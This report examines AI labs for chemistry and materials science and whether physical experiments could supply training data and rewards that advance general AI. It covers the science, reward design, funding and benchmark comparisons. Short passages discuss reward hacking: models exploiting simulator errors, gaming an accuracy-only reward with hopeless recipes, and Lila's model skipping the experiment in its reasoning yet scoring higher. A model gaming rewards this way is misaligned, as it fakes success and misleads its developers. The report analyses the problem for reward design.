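# AI for chemistry and materials as a route to general AI progress

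## Domain labs and the ways they could feed general AI

AI for chemistry and materials science is the use of machine learning to predict how molecules and solids behave, to propose new ones and, increasingly, to run the experiments that make and measure them. Chemists have simulated matter on computers for decades. More recently, a group of well-funded companies has begun training large models for one scientific field, or a few neighbouring ones, and building robotic laboratories for those models to use. In this report, a domain lab is a company or institute of this kind. A general lab trains models for all purposes. The best-known general labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their most capable models at any given time are the frontier models.

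Some founders of domain labs argue that experiments can teach AI things that no amount of text can. If they are right, most forecasts of AI progress leave out a source of progress, because they focus on the general labs and their chips, methods and benchmark scores. Rules could also fail to cover it, particularly rules that apply only above some amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). If the founders are wrong, a new superconductor company is relevant to forecasts about superconductors but to little else.

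### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During pre-training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens), which reaches zero only if the model gives every correct token a probability of one. Leading models of 2025 were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, according to *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026), a company profile for investors.

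Pre-training produces a base model, which can then be trained further. Mid-training continues with the same next-token objective on a large specialised corpus. Maini describes a corpus at Periodic Labs, a materials company, that ranges from crystal structures to accounts of how someone made a given material, and includes the company's own simulations and measurements.

Post-training comes last and shapes how the model behaves. The developer trains the model on worked examples, then uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For ChatGPT, the score came from a second model, which OpenAI had trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training for reasoning models relies on verifiable rewards, which come from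 a check of correctness such as a software test or a proof checker. Periodic's founders, who say "Nature is our RL environment," want physical experiments to provide that check.

### From a hypothesis to a measurement

Research on a new solid or molecule often starts with a calculation of its energy. An exact quantum-mechanical description of N electrons needs a function of 3N coordinates, which no computer can handle for more than a handful of atoms. Density functional theory (DFT) instead uses the electron density, a function of only three coordinates, and searches for the density with the lowest total energy. One term in that energy has no known exact formula that is practical to use, so every DFT result relies on an approximation. The energy E of atoms at positions R gives the forces on them, −∂E/∂R, which determine how the atoms move.

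In the usual implementations of DFT, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. Researchers can get around this by running DFT on many arrangements of atoms and training a neural network, called a machine-learned interatomic potential, on the results. The network predicts energies and forces directly from the atoms' positions, without modelling electrons. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, says such networks can make predictions of similar quality 10,000 times faster. In 2025, it and Meta released Open Molecules 2025, a training dataset of more than 100 million molecular snapshots of up to 350 atoms each. The DFT calculations for the dataset took six billion processor hours. Networks trained on DFT also inherit its errors, which is one reason people still build laboratories.

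In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry out much of the work. Periodic's first laboratory works with powders, which are mixed and heated to make a large share of solid materials. Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, a Periodic co-founder, has compared the dexterity this requires to that of the coffee-making robots in airports.

Suppose the aim is a better superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance below some critical temperature. A language model reads the literature on yttrium barium copper oxide, a ceramic that superconducts below about 92 kelvin, and proposes replacing part of the yttrium with another element. An interatomic potential is used to screen several hundred variants and discard those that would decompose into more stable compounds, and DFT rechecks the rest. Simulation can't go much further, because DFT predicts the critical temperature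 of copper oxides poorly. Next, a robot weighs the starting powders, grinds them together and heats them in a furnace at around 900 °C for many hours. An X-ray diffraction (XRD) machine then scatters X-rays off the product, producing a pattern of peaks that shows which crystal structures the sample contains. If the peaks match the intended structure, another instrument cools the sample and records its resistance, which drops suddenly to zero at the critical temperature.

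The software can use this result to pick the next recipe without changing the language model's parameters. The developer can also update those parameters by training on the result, either as mid-training text or as a reward.

The reward from a synthesis experiment can be ambiguous. If the measured peaks come from a half-reacted mixture, the idea about superconductivity is still untested, and the fault may lie in the heating schedule. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that once you synthesise a material you know definitively whether your prediction was right. Midha was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which led Periodic's first funding round. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and "partially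 informative". Zitnik's description of biomedicine fits a failed synthesis better than Midha's claim does.

### Three kinds of science AI

The term "AI for science" covers systems that have little in common and differ a good deal in what they could contribute to general AI.

Narrow predictors take in a structure and output an energy, a property or another structure. Examples include interatomic potentials and GNoME, the Google DeepMind system that predicted large numbers of new crystals. These systems cannot process language or follow instructions, and merging their parameters into a chatbot would not improve it. They could still help general AI indirectly. During training, a language model can use a predictor as a tool or receive rewards based on its predictions. A predictor might also help chemists find a material that makes chips faster.

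Language models specialised for science are typically base models trained further on scientific text, simulations and experimental records. Periodic Labs has built one, Periodic Neon, and its rival Lila Sciences is training what it calls a scientific reasoning model. Because these models share their basic design and training methods with frontier models, a dataset or reward that works for a specialised model may work for a general one with little change. If domain labs contribute to general AI through training, they will most likely do so through these models.

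General models can also act as scientific agents when a harness (the software, tools and instructions through which a model works on a task) lets them run simulations or order experiments. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, for instance, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others search for electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough for use in stacked chips. Here the general model does the scientific work itself, so there is no separate science model. But using a model does not train it. The general lab would have to obtain the experimental records and train on them, and a domain lab whose main asset is private data has a strong reason not to share them.

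Physicists sort their tools similarly. The review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) treats language-model agents that tune particle accelerators separately from models trained from scratch on collision data.

### Who runs domain labs, and on what money

Periodic Labs is the clearest case of a domain lab with roots in general AI. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT and former vice-president of research at OpenAI, founded it in San Francisco in May 2025 with Çubuk, who had led the GNoME work. Its declared goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than the best result its founders cite at ordinary pressure, about 135 kelvin (−138 °C). SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) reported that investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos put in $300 million in September 2025. Maini puts the resulting valuation at $1.3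 billion and says that the company reportedly had paying customers in the semiconductor industry by March 2026. In May 2026 gentic.news, citing Forbes, described a further round at a valuation of about $7.5 billion, led by AMP, an investment vehicle that Midha had since founded. Maini found no confirmation by mid-June that this round had closed, and attributes the higher valuation to early commercial traction "rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough".

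Lila Sciences, which the biotechnology investor Flagship Pioneering started in 2023, is broader, covering life sciences, chemistry and materials. In *Building Scientific Superintelligence to solve humankind's greatest challenges*, the company says it wants a single general platform for autonomous science in place of many narrow tools. It had raised $550 million by October 2025, according to its *Announcing Lila's $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025). In June 2026 it was in talks to raise about $2 billion more at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Bloomberg Tax, *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation*, 2026). On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced a programme of up to $100 million in which its researchers will use Lila's robotic laboratories. The first projects include work on data-centre cooling,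 aviation fuel, packaging and the material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026).

CuspAI, a two-year-old company in Cambridge, England, relies more on partners. In July 2026 it confirmed a $450 million funding round at a valuation of $2.6 billion and launched a coalition of more than 45 companies and research labs to pool data, laboratories and computing power. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) lists Samsung and three large makers of chip-manufacturing equipment (Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research) among the founding partners. Nvidia supplies computing power, and Meta contributes a model that simulates atoms.

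Several smaller companies do related work. Kevin Weil, formerly head of science at OpenAI, launched Warp Sciences in October 2026 to automate drug chemistry that American firms now outsource to China. It has raised $215 million at a valuation of $865 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Radical AI raised $55 million in 2025 and runs robotic laboratories at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, where its early work is on alloys for hypersonic flight. Orbital Industries, which also looks for new materials, raised $50 million in a round reported in May (Kahn, 2026, *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*). Confirmed funding for these six companies totals about $1.6 billion, less than Lila alone was seeking in June.

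Public institutions have plans too. The US government's Genesis Mission brings AI into the national laboratories, and in October 2026 CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, announced that it will build a model called FLARE with the French AI company Mistral. CERN now uses a series of separate algorithms to reconstruct particle collisions and spot odd signals. FLARE is meant to do all of this with one pretrained model that works across experiments. *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) describes two phases. The first covers jets, the narrow sprays of particles that fly out of a collision, and the second would extend the model to the whole collision. CERN's AI lead, Maurizio Pierini, calls the project "high-risk, high-gain" and acknowledges that the second phase may fail.

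The size of a science model alone gives little evidence of whether it is a step towards general AI, and FLARE is a useful example. It will be a science-specific foundation model, meaning a large model trained mainly on scientific data and adaptable to many uses within a field. Pierini expects it to use 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens and to be about as complex as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The upper figure is close to the amount of text used to train a leading language model of 2025. But FLARE is meant to represent collisions, which makes it more like a very large predictor than a chatbot that knows physics.

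### Four channels

A domain lab could affect general AI through training signal, hardware, people and methods, or money. These channels work on different timescales and fail for different reasons, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Training signal means data and rewards. Lila Sciences' *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* argues that laboratories can supply both, because every experiment produces tokens that never existed before and laboratories can act as verifiers for the large part of science that is otherwise hard to check. Periodic says its data will also include failures. Its launch statement, quoted in part in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), notes that scientists seldom publish negative results, so a model trained only on journals learns from a biased sample. This signal would help general AI only if somebody trains a general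 model on it and the training transfers, meaning that it improves the model on tasks unlike those it trained on. Lila expects its gains to spread across all of science. Periodic's founders are more careful, and acknowledge that they do not know how well a system would generalise from superconductivity to magnetism, let alone to fluid mechanics. A contribution to general AI would also have to extend to fields like software or law, which neither company's expectations cover.

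The hardware channel does not require a model's skills to transfer to other domains, because a better insulator, coolant or chip material would make computing cheaper for every developer. Periodic's launch statement mentions speeding up Moore's Law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip), and Midha says the company is already helping chipmakers with heat. The weak point is getting from a laboratory sample to factory production. When Amazon announced its programme with Lila, it said that research usually stops once a material passes a laboratory test, and that the material then proves too expensive, too fragile or impossible to make in quantity.

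So far, people and methods have mostly moved from general labs to domain labs. Fedus and Weil left OpenAI, and Çubuk left Google. Çubuk said in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (Physics Today, 2026) that it had been difficult to build a laboratory inside a big software company, and that language-model researchers and physicists don't usually work together. Methods could also move back to general labs. A team that works out how to do reinforcement learning from sparse, late and noisy feedback would have a method that is useful far outside chemistry, since many valuable tasks in business and research give that kind of feedback. Staff can take such a method to a new employer even if the lab never shares its data. In the meantime, researchers who work at domain labs are not available to general labs.

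Money is the channel for which it is least clear whether domain labs speed up or slow down general AI progress. Success in materials could draw new investors and customers into AI, and part of what they spend goes to the companies that supply all AI developers. Lila buys most of its cloud computing from Amazon, and Nvidia, which has invested in Periodic, Lila and Radical AI, sells the chips that such firms train on. But investors might otherwise have put the same money into a general lab, in which case domain labs slow general progress a little.

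### Where the main views part

Four views come up again and again in arguments about domain labs:

1. Experiments will supply data and rewards that text cannot, and general models trained on them will be better for it.
2. General models will overtake domain labs in their own fields, because scale and broad training beat specialised data.
3. Physical experiments are too slow and too expensive to affect general AI soon, whatever their value to science.
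4. Science AI can be a separate alternative to general AI, and can deliver new materials and medicines without ever more capable general systems.

Some of these views are more compatible than their supporters suggest. A general lab could overtake every domain lab by buying or copying their experiments, and then the first two views would both be right. Lila's philosophy shows how close they are. The company appeals to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems built around human expertise. Lila uses this argument against narrow scientific tools, but a general lab could use the same argument against Lila.

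The first and fourth views are harder to reconcile. If training on experiments makes a model better at reasoning in general, a company trying to build only an AI scientist will end up with something more general than it planned. If the gains stay inside materials science, the separate path looks more feasible, and domain labs matter less to a forecast of general AI, at least as a source of training gains. The third view depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run in a day, how much a model learns from each, and how far simulation can replace physical experiments.

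## The case for experiments as training for general models

The founders of Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences give much the same reasons for building laboratories. In its strongest form, their argument goes like this:

1. Public text is finite, and leading models have already trained on most of the useful part.
2. The scientific literature is noisy, leaves out detail and rarely reports failures.
3. Models become good at what developers train them on.
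4. AI coding advanced quickly because software can check the results.
5. Experiments supply both new data and a check.
6. So models trained on experiments will gain abilities that text cannot give them.

In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), Andy Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, says that AI has largely exhausted the internet's text and that only a small fraction of that text is science.

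Collecting more papers would not solve the problem, because the papers are unreliable. Liam Fedus gives an example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview with both Periodic founders. An engineer at the company looked up a physical property and found published values that spanned many orders of magnitude. Pre-training can't fix this, because it minimizes the average of −log p, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Even a perfect learner would only reproduce the scatter. Ekin Doğuş Çubuk says that published formation enthalpies (the heat a compound absorbs or gives off as it forms from its elements) are also too noisy for a model trained on them to predict the next one.

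Papers also omit information. Fedus said in an October 2026 interview that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus*, 2026, in Chinese). A one-sentence report that a team synthesised a material can leave out a huge number of choices about how they did it. Unpublished failures bias the record further.

A much larger general model may not overcome these problems, based on Çubuk's work on scaling laws. A model's error often falls as a power law, N^−α, where N is the number of training examples. Çubuk found that error on unfamiliar tasks also falls as a power law, but sometimes with an α so small that the improvement is useless in practice. Halving the error takes four times as much data when α is 0.5, but about a million times as much when α is 0.05. It is therefore better to collect data that resembles the target task.

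Coding is the founders' main example of what a good check can do. Fedus says the reward models behind the first ChatGPT captured style and intent but not whether an answer was correct. Coding agents improved once they could make long attempts, run them against tests and correct their mistakes. His interviewer added that GitHub, the main public store of code, holds many ready-made tests, and that most sciences have nothing like it.

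An experiment can fill that gap, and it also lets the model act. Fedus imagines a system that has surveyed everything humans know and run every useful simulation. It would still have only a list of hypotheses, and someone would have to go to the laboratory to find out which was true. Çubuk told Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, that an experiment might return only three numbers and still confirm or refute a great many simulations.

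### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument has a modest conclusion, that training on materials experiments makes a model better at materials science, and a strong one, that it makes the model better in general, including at software or law. The claim that models become good at what developers train them on supports the modest conclusion but counts against the strong one, since it suggests that materials data would produce a materials expert. The strong conclusion also requires the assumption that learning in one field improves performance in distant ones.

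Periodic's founders argue for the modest conclusion. Asked why ever-larger general models won't solve physics, Fedus described a coding model that keeps improving at writing software and said "that model is not going to then cure cancer". He advised researchers to "do a beeline for the thing you care about". He also said that mixing datasets doesn't guarantee generalisation, and that the hope is for each dataset to improve performance on the others. Çubuk is somewhat more hopeful. He wants one model to be good at both physics and chemistry, because many discoveries lie between fields. He told Latitude Media that training on scientific reasoning might improve generalisation to unfamiliar problems, but presented this as an open question.

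Lila Sciences goes further and promises gains "across all of science", but not beyond it. According to Brodsky in *The scientific sprint*, its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, defines scientific superintelligence as carrying out every step of the scientific method "at a level beyond human intelligence". A system could meet that definition and still be mediocre at work outside science, such as law.

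Beam takes Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" to mean that one model trained across biology, chemistry and materials should beat a set of specialist models. In a Latent Space podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026), he said that anyone building a coding assistant ten years ago would have collected only code, leaving out the Shakespeare and the recipes that turned out to help. "The core bet that we're making," he said, "is that is true for science." If the bet is right, each new field will need less data of its own, and a field close to those the model was trained on may need none.

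The interviewers reasonably objected that poems and recipes are both written in ordinary language, whereas quantum physics and cell biology deal with different things at different scales. Beam replied that scientists in all these fields write to each other in words and use tools, so there must be a common reasoning process that a model can learn. His reply makes spillover plausible for planning experiments and interpreting evidence, but it is less convincing for factual knowledge, such as which oxides decompose at 900 °C.

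Beam comes closest to the strong conclusion in his January 2026 essay, where he writes that autonomous experiments will generate the tokens needed "to train the next generation of AI". He ends by saying that the internet taught AI to process existing knowledge, while science "will teach it to create new knowledge". Read alone, these lines are about AI as a whole, but the essay's stated goal is scientific superintelligence, and six months later he limited the bet to science. In these statements, neither company's leaders claim that chemistry experiments will make a model better at unrelated work.

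### From a measurement to a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn to make the modified yttrium barium copper oxide from the earlier example. The model writes four proposals. Each gives a composition and a furnace temperature, and predicts what fraction of the product will have the intended crystal structure. Robots make the four samples, and XRD measures that fraction in each.

The developer then needs a formula that turns the outcome into a score. One simple formula is R = m − 0.5 × |m − p|, where m is the measured fraction and p is the predicted one. It rewards a good product and penalizes an inaccurate prediction. The numbers below are invented, and the "true" column shows what a perfect instrument would have found.

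| Proposal | Yttrium replaced | Furnace | Predicted | True | Measured | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 850 °C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| B | 10% | 900 °C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| C | 10% | 930 °C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| D | 20% | 980 °C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

The average reward is 0.40. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer moves the model's parameters in the direction Σ Aᵢ ∇log P(i), where Aᵢ is the last column and P(i) is the probability the model gives proposal i. This makes B and C more likely and A and D less likely. If the model could choose only among these four proposals and started with 25% on each, one update with a step size of 1 would change the probabilities to about 22%, 28%, 33% and 17% for A, B, C and D.

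B is a better recipe than C, but measurement error made B's result 0.10 too low and C's 0.10 too high, so the update favours C. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, single measurements will rank these two recipes in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Making and measuring each sample four times and averaging the results halves the error and reduces that figure to about 8%, but takes four times as much work. Noise affects the comparison with D less, because D is much worse than the others. A model trained on noisy experiments can therefore learn to avoid bad recipes well before it can learn to choose between good ones.

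If the developer rewarded only accurate forecasts, the model could score perfectly by proposing hopeless recipes and predicting that they would fail. Çubuk calls the choice of reward an empirical question and expects Periodic to try several.

Some attempts can be checked without a laboratory experiment. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a talk about his work at Periodic, Agarwal describes three levels of checks. A neural network gives a rough score within minutes, a physics simulation takes from several minutes to hours, and a laboratory experiment takes several hours. The model may have been updated many times before the laboratory result arrives, so it has to be trained on attempts made by an outdated version.

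At the time of the talk, Periodic was using reinforcement learning on a narrower task than the one in the table. The model receives an XRD pattern from the laboratory and names the crystal structures in the sample. Software then calculates the pattern those structures would produce and adjusts the details to fit the measurement, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the calculated pattern matches the measured one, the model earns a reward. Agarwal calls this task weakly verifiable because peaks from different structures overlap and the instrument adds noise. It is a sensible place to start because experts still do most of this work by hand, and the model can practise on stored patterns without a new furnace run for every attempt. But the reward is for interpreting an experiment that has already happened. Agarwal described the next step as training a model to propose better experiments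 and closing the whole loop.

Training on experiments also requires good records. Fedus says Periodic wants the hypothesis, procedure and result of every experiment, because a twenty-year-old simulation file is almost useless if nobody knows what it was for or whether it counted as a success. The company tried having its scientists wear GoPro cameras, but they didn't like it and now use voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

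### Why Periodic began with materials and superconductors

Materials science offers relatively fast experiments, a tolerable amount of noise and simulators for many kinds of material. It also has customers, since chipmakers, aerospace firms and energy companies depend on better materials.

Superconductors have other advantages as a target. Çubuk points out in The Cognitive Revolution interview that superconductivity is a phase transition, and that the critical temperature usually depends more on the crystal itself than on defects or how the grains fit together. Many other useful properties depend heavily on such details, which simulators handle badly. Progress is also easy to score by checking whether a new material beats the current record. Trying to beat it forces the company to automate synthesis and measurement, which would be useful even if the attempt failed.

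Çubuk likes the critical temperature as a reward because it is hard to "reward hack", meaning that a model can't easily score well without doing what the developer wanted. It is harder to hack than a simulator, whose errors a model can learn to exploit, but a resistance reading can still mislead. In 2023 a Korean team took a sharp drop in the resistance of a compound called LK-99 as a sign of superconductivity, but other laboratories traced the drop to a copper sulphide impurity. Another problem is that most new compounds don't superconduct at any temperature the laboratory can reach, so nearly every attempt would score zero and the model would learn very little. Most of the training signal will have to come from intermediate rewards, such as making the intended crystal.

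### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

The best-known version of the wider argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton (2025), two reinforcement-learning researchers with no domain lab to promote. They argue that imitating people can make AI competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones. They expect data from agents' own interactions with the world to exceed human data in both quantity and importance. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

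Their main point about rewards is that if an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the model can never learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. A "grounded" reward comes instead from the consequences of the action. Lila's model, for example, was proposing catalysts for making hydrogen from water without platinum-group metals. An in-house expert with some 40 papers on the subject found the early suggestions boring and the later ones stupid. According to StationLM's transcript, the later ones became the company's best catalysts of this kind. If the expert's opinion had been the reward, training would have steered the model away from them.

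Silver and Sutton also offer a historical argument. A model trained only on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing ideas against the world, so a model trained only on present-day text will probably repeat present-day mistakes.

Silver and Sutton also hypothesize that one well-chosen reward might produce broad intelligence, because pursuing even a simple goal in a complex environment can require a wide range of skills. Çubuk describes the superconductor goal in a similar way, since reaching it means learning to read papers, run simulations, plan syntheses and interpret measurements. However, those skills are all scientific.

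Their essay makes a much stronger case for learning from experience than for learning in laboratories. The rewards they list include profits, exam results, heart rates and energy use, and an AI lab building general models could collect many of these through its existing products. Even their example of a model looking for a stronger material gets its reward from a simulator. They also suggest that the time physical experience takes may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

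Sutton is an awkward authority for companies that build on language models. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News) reports his prediction that people will come to see such models as a "momentary fixation", and his view that most existing algorithms can't keep learning as they go. He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Periodic trains an existing language model further, then moves to the next, better model as its base. This adds a grounded reward but is some way from the lifelong learning Sutton has in mind.

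### The premises most open to doubt

Developers can generate new training data wherever a computer can check the answer, as they did for AlphaProof, so the dwindling supply of public text does not show that AI needs laboratories. 机器之心 reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, and no chemistry laboratory was involved. A domain lab can reply that a proof checker will never show whether an alloy cracks at high temperature. That reply supports the modest conclusion well, but the strong one requires experiments to be a better source of general ability than mathematics, software and office work, where feedback is much cheaper.

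Experiments are also a poorer check on a model's answers than the comparison with coding suggests. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind says AI has the most impact where evaluation is objective, rapid and scalable, according to Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. A measurement can be fairly objective, but furnace runs are slow, and scaling them up requires more furnaces. Zitnik observes that the recent advances on long-open mathematical problems came from methods that generate and score very large numbers of candidates, which costly tests rule out.

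A correct measurement doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Beam says that during Lila's training, the model's written reasoning sometimes collapsed into repeating the final answer or skipped the experiment altogether, and that this sometimes earned higher rewards for unknown reasons. This hardly matters to a company that only wants the catalyst, but it matters a good deal for the strong conclusion, because Beam expects a general way of reasoning to carry over from one field to another.

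The weakest premise is spillover into distant fields. Fedus assumes little spillover in the cancer example, while Beam assumes a lot in the Shakespeare example. Çubuk's power laws allow for a middle case, in which training on experiments improves a model at everything, but very slowly at tasks far from the laboratory. The strong conclusion would then be true but of little practical use, because a general lab that wanted a model to be better at legal work would do better to spend its money on training it for that.

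## The case that general models will overtake domain labs

If developers get abilities by training for them, a general lab can make a model good at chemistry by training it on chemistry. People who expect general labs to overtake domain labs think that advances in general models lead to advances in science more than the reverse, and that a specialist's lead rarely lasts long. They point out that general models have overtaken specialists before, that domain labs build on base models trained by others, and that a general lab can buy or produce experimental data whenever it wants.

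At a June 2026 event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI a "general-purpose technology that helps us make sense of" biology's complexity (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). He added that "we don't know for sure" whether it will become a general scientific collaborator. His colleague Zubair Jandali, who sells to healthcare and life-science companies, went further, saying that "Claude can run the work". Jandali argued that AI has already changed coding irreversibly and that science, like coding, is a loop of trying something, analysing the result and trying again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes the narrower claim that the model can work directly in scientists' specialised software and help them decide what to investigate next.

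Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years the company's strategy had been "to focus on grand challenges" and that it "has evolved". The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the company has broken up the group behind AlphaFold, its protein-structure predictor, and moved many of its members to projects built on Gemini, its general model.

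The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe objects to comparisons of this kind between technology and medicine. He uses the term "Andy Grove Fallacy", after the former head of Intel, for the assumption that learning how an evolved system works can scale like engineering a system you built yourself. Amodei basically agrees that biology is much messier than chips. But this messiness slows domain labs too, so Lowe's objection is a reason to expect slow science, not to expect specialists to win.

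Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known theoretical support for this view from an independent researcher. Its examples include programs that used general methods but could play only chess or only Go. The essay is a good argument against writing chemists' rules of thumb into software, but it gives much less reason to think that a broad model will beat a narrower one that uses the same methods and has more relevant data.

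### Specialists that lost their lead

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science, trained on a corpus of 106 billion tokens of papers, textbooks, chemical formulas and similar material. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because the model wrote fluent scientific nonsense. But Galactica scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 8.8% for PaLM, Google's much larger general model. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed, so Galactica used about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, about an eighth of PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴.

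BloombergGPT followed in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The 50-billion-parameter model, which the financial-data company Bloomberg trained on data that was about half financial text, beat general models of similar size on most financial tasks.

Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 on mathematics in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) and on medicine in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those published for BloombergGPT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for the sentiment and name-finding tasks, which use F1, a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

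| Task | Specialist | Specialist's score | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Galactica | 20 | 43 |
| Medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | Galactica | 53 | 72 |
| Questions on medical abstracts (PubMedQA) | Galactica | 78 | 75 |
| Calculations from financial reports (ConvFinQA) | BloombergGPT | 43 | 76 |
| Sentiment of financial news | BloombergGPT | 51 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial documents | BloombergGPT | 61 | 57 |

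GPT-4 won easily on the tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while the specialists kept small leads on two tasks that depend more on reading a particular kind of document. This is good evidence that a specialist can lose its lead within months. It doesn't show that general data is better than specialised data, because GPT-4 was probably far larger than either specialist and trained with far more compute, though OpenAI has never published either figure. OpenAI also mixed practice problems from MATH into GPT-4's training data, so part of its apparent general advantage over a specialist came from specialist data.

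A third model from the same period makes the history less discouraging for today's domain labs. In June 2022 Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6% on MATH, well above both PaLM and Galactica, a science model built from scratch. Periodic now uses much the same approach, adding specialised training to a general model.

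BloombergGPT is also a poor test of how much private data helps. Most of its financial text came from web pages, news and company filings, and Bloomberg's own writing made up less than 1% of the training mixture. A general lab could collect similar text without Bloomberg's help, but not unpublished records of ten thousand furnace runs.

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a cleaner comparison, because one company built both the specialist systems and the general one. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had trained this version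 on theorem-proving data, so here too the general model gained the skill through deliberate training. Mathematics is about the easiest field for this, because proofs are so easy to check.

### Building on someone else's base model

Periodic builds on existing language models, so its progress depends partly on progress in general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their best models, so a domain lab has to start from a weaker model unless it has a partnership with one of these companies.

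Suppose a base model scores 50 on a set of materials tasks, and a domain lab raises its score to 60 by training it on private experiments. Six months later, a new general model scores 65. If the lab can get access to the new model, it can train it on the same experiments. If the data still adds 10 points, the lab is ahead again at 75. But if the new model has already learned most of what the data contains, the gain might be only 2 points, and customers may not pay for that.

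The strong form of the absorption argument therefore holds only if the gain from specialised data shrinks as base models improve. Testing this requires comparing the newest base model with and without that data. The GPT-4 studies compared an old specialist with a new general model, so they can't show whether the gain shrinks. Comparing Periodic's Neon with GPT-6 Astra is more current, but it still involves two different base models.

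### Science scores in late 2026

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show which parts of science have gained most from general progress. All scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks done on a computer) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry, internal) | 47.4 | 49.3 |
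| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.6 | 96.0 |

Astra's score for computer-based research nearly tripled, while its medicinal chemistry score rose by two points. Points on different tests aren't worth the same amount, and GPQA had almost no room left to improve. But GeneBench Pro and MedChemBench had plenty of room, and their scores rose only a little with the new generation of general model. This pattern fits the domain labs' case fairly well, because Astra became much better at operating scientific software but not much better at medicinal chemistry.

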